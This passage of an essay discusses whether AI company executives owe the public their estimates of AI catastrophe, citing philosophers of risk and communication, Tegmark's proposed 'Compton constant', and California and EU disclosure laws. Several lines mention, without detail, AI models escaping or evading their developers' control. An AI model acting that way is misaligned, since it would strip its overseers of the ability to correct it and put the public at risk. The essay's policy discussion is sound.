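An executive might say that his estimate is only good enough for the company's own planning. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) helps show why this position could make sense. Scientists accept a claim only when the evidence is strong, which keeps textbooks reliable, but a decision-maker who ignored all weaker evidence of danger would be reckless. If early studies suggest that a chemical harms people, a factory may be right to stop using it years before the harm is scientifically established. Hansson thinks scientists should still judge such evidence, but against a standard of proof suited to the decision.

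So a number can be too weak for a scientific journal and still be useful in a company's planning. That weakness doesn't justify keeping it secret. People who live downstream of the factory also have to decide whether to drink the water, and they have no reason to demand stronger proof than the factory's managers did. Voters deciding whether to support a law on AI are in the same position. If a 25% estimate is solid enough to help a company decide whether to train its next model, it is solid enough to share with the people who would suffer if that decision went wrong.

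When an executive gives colleagues an estimate, they can ask where it came from, and he can change it the next week without causing a scandal. Neither is possible when he gives it to newspaper readers. This is a good reason to publish his explanation with the figure, but a poor reason to publish nothing.

The executive could instead plausibly deny that his estimate guides anything. OpenAI could follow the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release, without anyone having a p(doom). As Häggström describes it, the framework rated each model from low to critical in four areas: hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act on its own. The highest rating became the overall rating, which determined what the company could do with the model.

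One way to test whether an estimate matters is to ask the executive what he would have done if it had been a tenth as high. He might still have approved a routine release that passed its tests. It seems less likely that he would still have delayed training by six weeks or started a company to make AI safer. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for decisions that set a company's course than for everyday ones. If an executive said that a tenfold change in the risk of killing everyone wouldn't affect even those major decisions, his indifference would be much more worrying than his estimate.

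### Do experts have to be sincere?

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and considers it dangerous to claim that they do.

John's case against sincerity is the most relevant to p(doom). *Scientific deceit* (John, 2018) gives the example of a creationist geologist who reports the accepted facts about the Earth's distant past. The geologist is insincere but does nothing wrong. But a climate scientist who believes that warming will be worse than feared may act wrongly by announcing this as a scientist before other researchers have reviewed the evidence. John judges a claim by whether it meets the profession's public standards, regardless of what the speaker privately believes.

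No estimate of AI catastrophe meets such a standard, so on John's view nobody should announce one as a scientific finding. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on the executive being a scientist. The family in the taxi would want to know what the driver thought of the jump, even if the driver had never studied bridges, because the driver is steering. The roles of executive and scientist are easy to confuse when a distinguished researcher holds both. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize in chemistry, so many people would take his number for science unless he told them otherwise.

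John worries about openness because he thinks most people have a naive picture of how science works. According to the summary in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023), he fears that seeing how messy science normally is could destroy trust that it deserves. Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less* also argues that some kinds of openness reduce trust.

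Figdor replies that institutions have to earn trust through openness when they can't take it for granted, as newspapers do when they explain how they checked a story. AI companies are in much the same position. Losing trust is also only harmful if the trust was justified. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, some readers presumably trusted the company less, and they may have been right to.

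John also thinks that admitting uncertainty can backfire, because politicians may treat it as an excuse to do nothing. In one of his examples, a shepherd sees a single wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking the sheep, because the townsfolk would not come for one. They then correctly believe that the sheep are in danger. An executive who believed the risk was 5% might similarly say 25% to get the attention of Congress, or say "very low" because he thought panic would do more harm than AI.

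Figdor objects that the shepherd treats other people's beliefs as tools, however good the cause. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position. There is also a practical problem, because the townsfolk will count the wolves once they get there and may stay at home next time.

John asks unusually little of experts, but even he condemns "wishful speaking", in which a scientist makes a claim that the evidence doesn't establish because it would be useful for people to believe it. His example is an epidemiologist who, to keep vaccination rates up, calls a vaccine safe before the evidence shows that it is. If executives must meet the same standard, they may not call the risk "very low" just to calm customers or put it at "25%" just to impress investors. John's argument therefore leaves the duty not to deceive in place.

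### When silence deceives

John thinks that silence can also be deceptive. Suppose a senior epidemiologist knows that a vaccine hasn't been shown to be safe, but stays out of the public debate because people will take her silence to mean that it is safe. She deceives them as surely as if she had said so. An unknown researcher who doesn't publish a dull result deceives nobody, because nobody draws any conclusion from the silence.

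This gives executives a duty to volunteer some information. Airline passengers assume somebody has checked the aircraft, and people who use a new AI model may assume the same about the model. If the company knows this is false, it can't keep quiet. After the headlines of autumn 2026, few people can have taken silence as proof that AI poses no risk of extinction, so executives probably don't have to keep repeating their general fears. They have a stronger duty to reveal what the public has no reason to suspect, such as an alarming test result from last month.

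Publishing only the good news is no better. John imagines an epidemiologist who tells radio listeners three true, reassuring facts about a vaccine but never mentions that animal studies found side effects. A company would mislead people in the same way if it publicised the tests its model had passed and hid those it had failed.

### Two rules of conversation

John explains the epidemiologist's offence with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation requires. Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" set out what people expect of each other when they talk, and another of its rules is not to say anything for which you lack adequate evidence. Hassabis relies on the rule about evidence when he refuses to give a number that would sound too precise, while a reporter who presses Altman for at least a range relies on the rule about information.

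Grice noticed that these rules can conflict. In his example, someone planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives, and the speaker answers only that it is somewhere in the south. The traveller needs more than that, but will probably conclude that the speaker doesn't know the town and would rather not guess.

Altman's "very low" similarly implies that he can't be more exact. If he can't, he misleads nobody. But if he still thinks the risk is about 2%, the figure Smith reports he once gave, he is like someone who knows the friend's address but doesn't give it. John sees no important moral difference between what scientists say and what they imply, because the public usually can't check either.

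A hedged estimate can satisfy both rules, because the hedge changes what the speaker is claiming. Someone who says "The risk is 10%" is making a claim about AI and needs evidence about AI. If he says instead, "My own guess is between 2% and 30%, and I couldn't defend any particular figure in that range," he is describing his own state of mind, and nobody has better evidence about that than he does. He is also being as informative as he honestly can, even if a listener who needs to know whether the risk is below 10% still can't tell.

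People have to be able to notice the hedge. Discussing the seismologists who made claims about the risk before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, John argues that scientists can't escape responsibility by pointing out that their words were literally true. An executive who mumbled "of course, nobody knows" before a dramatic figure, expecting every headline to drop the hedge, would have a poor defence.

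Grice's rules don't require an executive to answer. They apply to people who are trying to cooperate, and Grice allowed a speaker to opt out openly, for instance by saying "my lips are sealed". An executive who says "I have an estimate, but I won't tell you what it is" breaks neither rule and deceives nobody. Executives don't seem to say this, perhaps because it sounds much worse than "nobody knows". If refusing is wrong, it is because of the risk they impose on the person asking.

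### Would the number help anyone choose?

Harford doubts that a probability alone would be much use, even if accurate. He recalls planners at a large mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfect, but they had given little thought to whether people would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and games consoles. He thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

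A politician who learned that the true p(doom) was 10% could be in the same position. One executive might say 10% because he fears that terrorists will steal a model and use it to design a virus. Another might say 10% because he fears that a model will escape human control on its own. The first fear calls for better security and closer checks on users, while the second may call for a halt to training. The politician couldn't tell from the number alone which law to pass.

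But a probability helps with the earlier decision of whether to take precautions at all. The mainframe company needed to know both that demand was growing and what customers would buy. Harford's objection is a better argument for explaining the number than for keeping it secret.

Harford also points out that forecasts often serve the forecaster. He tells of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who correctly predicted a lady's death. Alarmed, the king decided to have him executed, but first asked him when he himself would die. The astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king. Having to explain a forecast makes this kind of trick harder, since the astrologer would have struggled to say how he arrived at three days.

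A listener also has to allow for honest mistakes. Hansson observes that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000. A listener thinks there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is badly flawed, and that the risk is 10% if it is. The listener's overall estimate is then:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

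That is 0.5%, about fifty times the executive's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. A more precise number from him would barely change this estimate, but his reasons and the company's test results could change it a lot because they would help the listener judge how likely he is to be mistaken.

### A duty to calculate

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks companies should do more than report their leaders' opinions. In 2025 he called on them to calculate the "Compton constant". *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper he wrote with three students, defines this as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hoped that if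 several companies agreed on a method and published their results, they would create political pressure for safety. He calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could threaten humanity.

The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly approved the first nuclear test in July 1945 after estimating the chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Tegmark's paper calls this story apocryphal and puts the estimate at less than three in 100,000. PC Gamer puts it at slightly less than one in three million, about a hundred times lower.

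The surviving calculation was more cautious than either figure suggests. Häggström quotes the physicists' report, which dates from 1946, after the test. It found that ignition was very unlikely but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

The physicists could at least base their work on what they knew about nuclear reactions. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI, so a company forced to produce a percentage would have to guess many of the inputs. The public might then trust the result more than an executive's hunch, even though it would be no better founded.

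Tegmark's proposal closes a loophole, however. If executives only have to disclose estimates they already have, they can avoid the duty by never making one. We don't usually accept this from people who endanger others. A builder who puts up a tower without testing the ground can't defend himself by saying he never assessed the soil. Companies could have a duty to attempt the calculation and publish it with every guess marked, even if the final percentage deserved little confidence.

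### What an executive owes

The table shows what I would expect of each duty.

| | Not to deceive | To answer when asked | To volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | Give only a figure he believes | Only if he has one | No |
| A rough magnitude | "Very low" must match what he thinks | Yes, or say openly that he has none | Before decisions that depend on it |
| His reasons | Give the real ones | Yes | Yes, for the same decisions |
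| The evidence | Don't hide the bad results | Yes, unless publication is dangerous | Yes, if the public would otherwise assume that all is well |

The exception for dangerous evidence is narrow. John accepts that scientists may have good reason not to publish instructions for building a bomb, however well established the instructions are. But a company whose model helped to design a virus could still tell the public that this had happened, and give the details only to a regulator.

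### What the law requires

California and the European Union both make AI companies publish some information about catastrophic risk. Neither requires executives to publish their personal estimates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They send summaries of the risks from models they use only internally to the state's emergency services office instead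 of publishing them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents to regulators. The main document they must publish is a summary of their training data. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have, also agree to estimate the probability and severity of several risks, including loss of control, although they may use words instead of numbers. They send the results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

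These rules mostly concern evidence and procedures. Where they call for an estimate, it is the company's estimate for a particular model, so an executive can comply without revealing whether he thinks AI as a whole is more likely than not to end in catastrophe.

California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could plausibly apply to a chief executive speaking for the company. An executive who answers a reporter's question therefore takes a small legal risk that he could avoid by saying nothing, but the exception should protect him if he gives an honest guess and says it is one.
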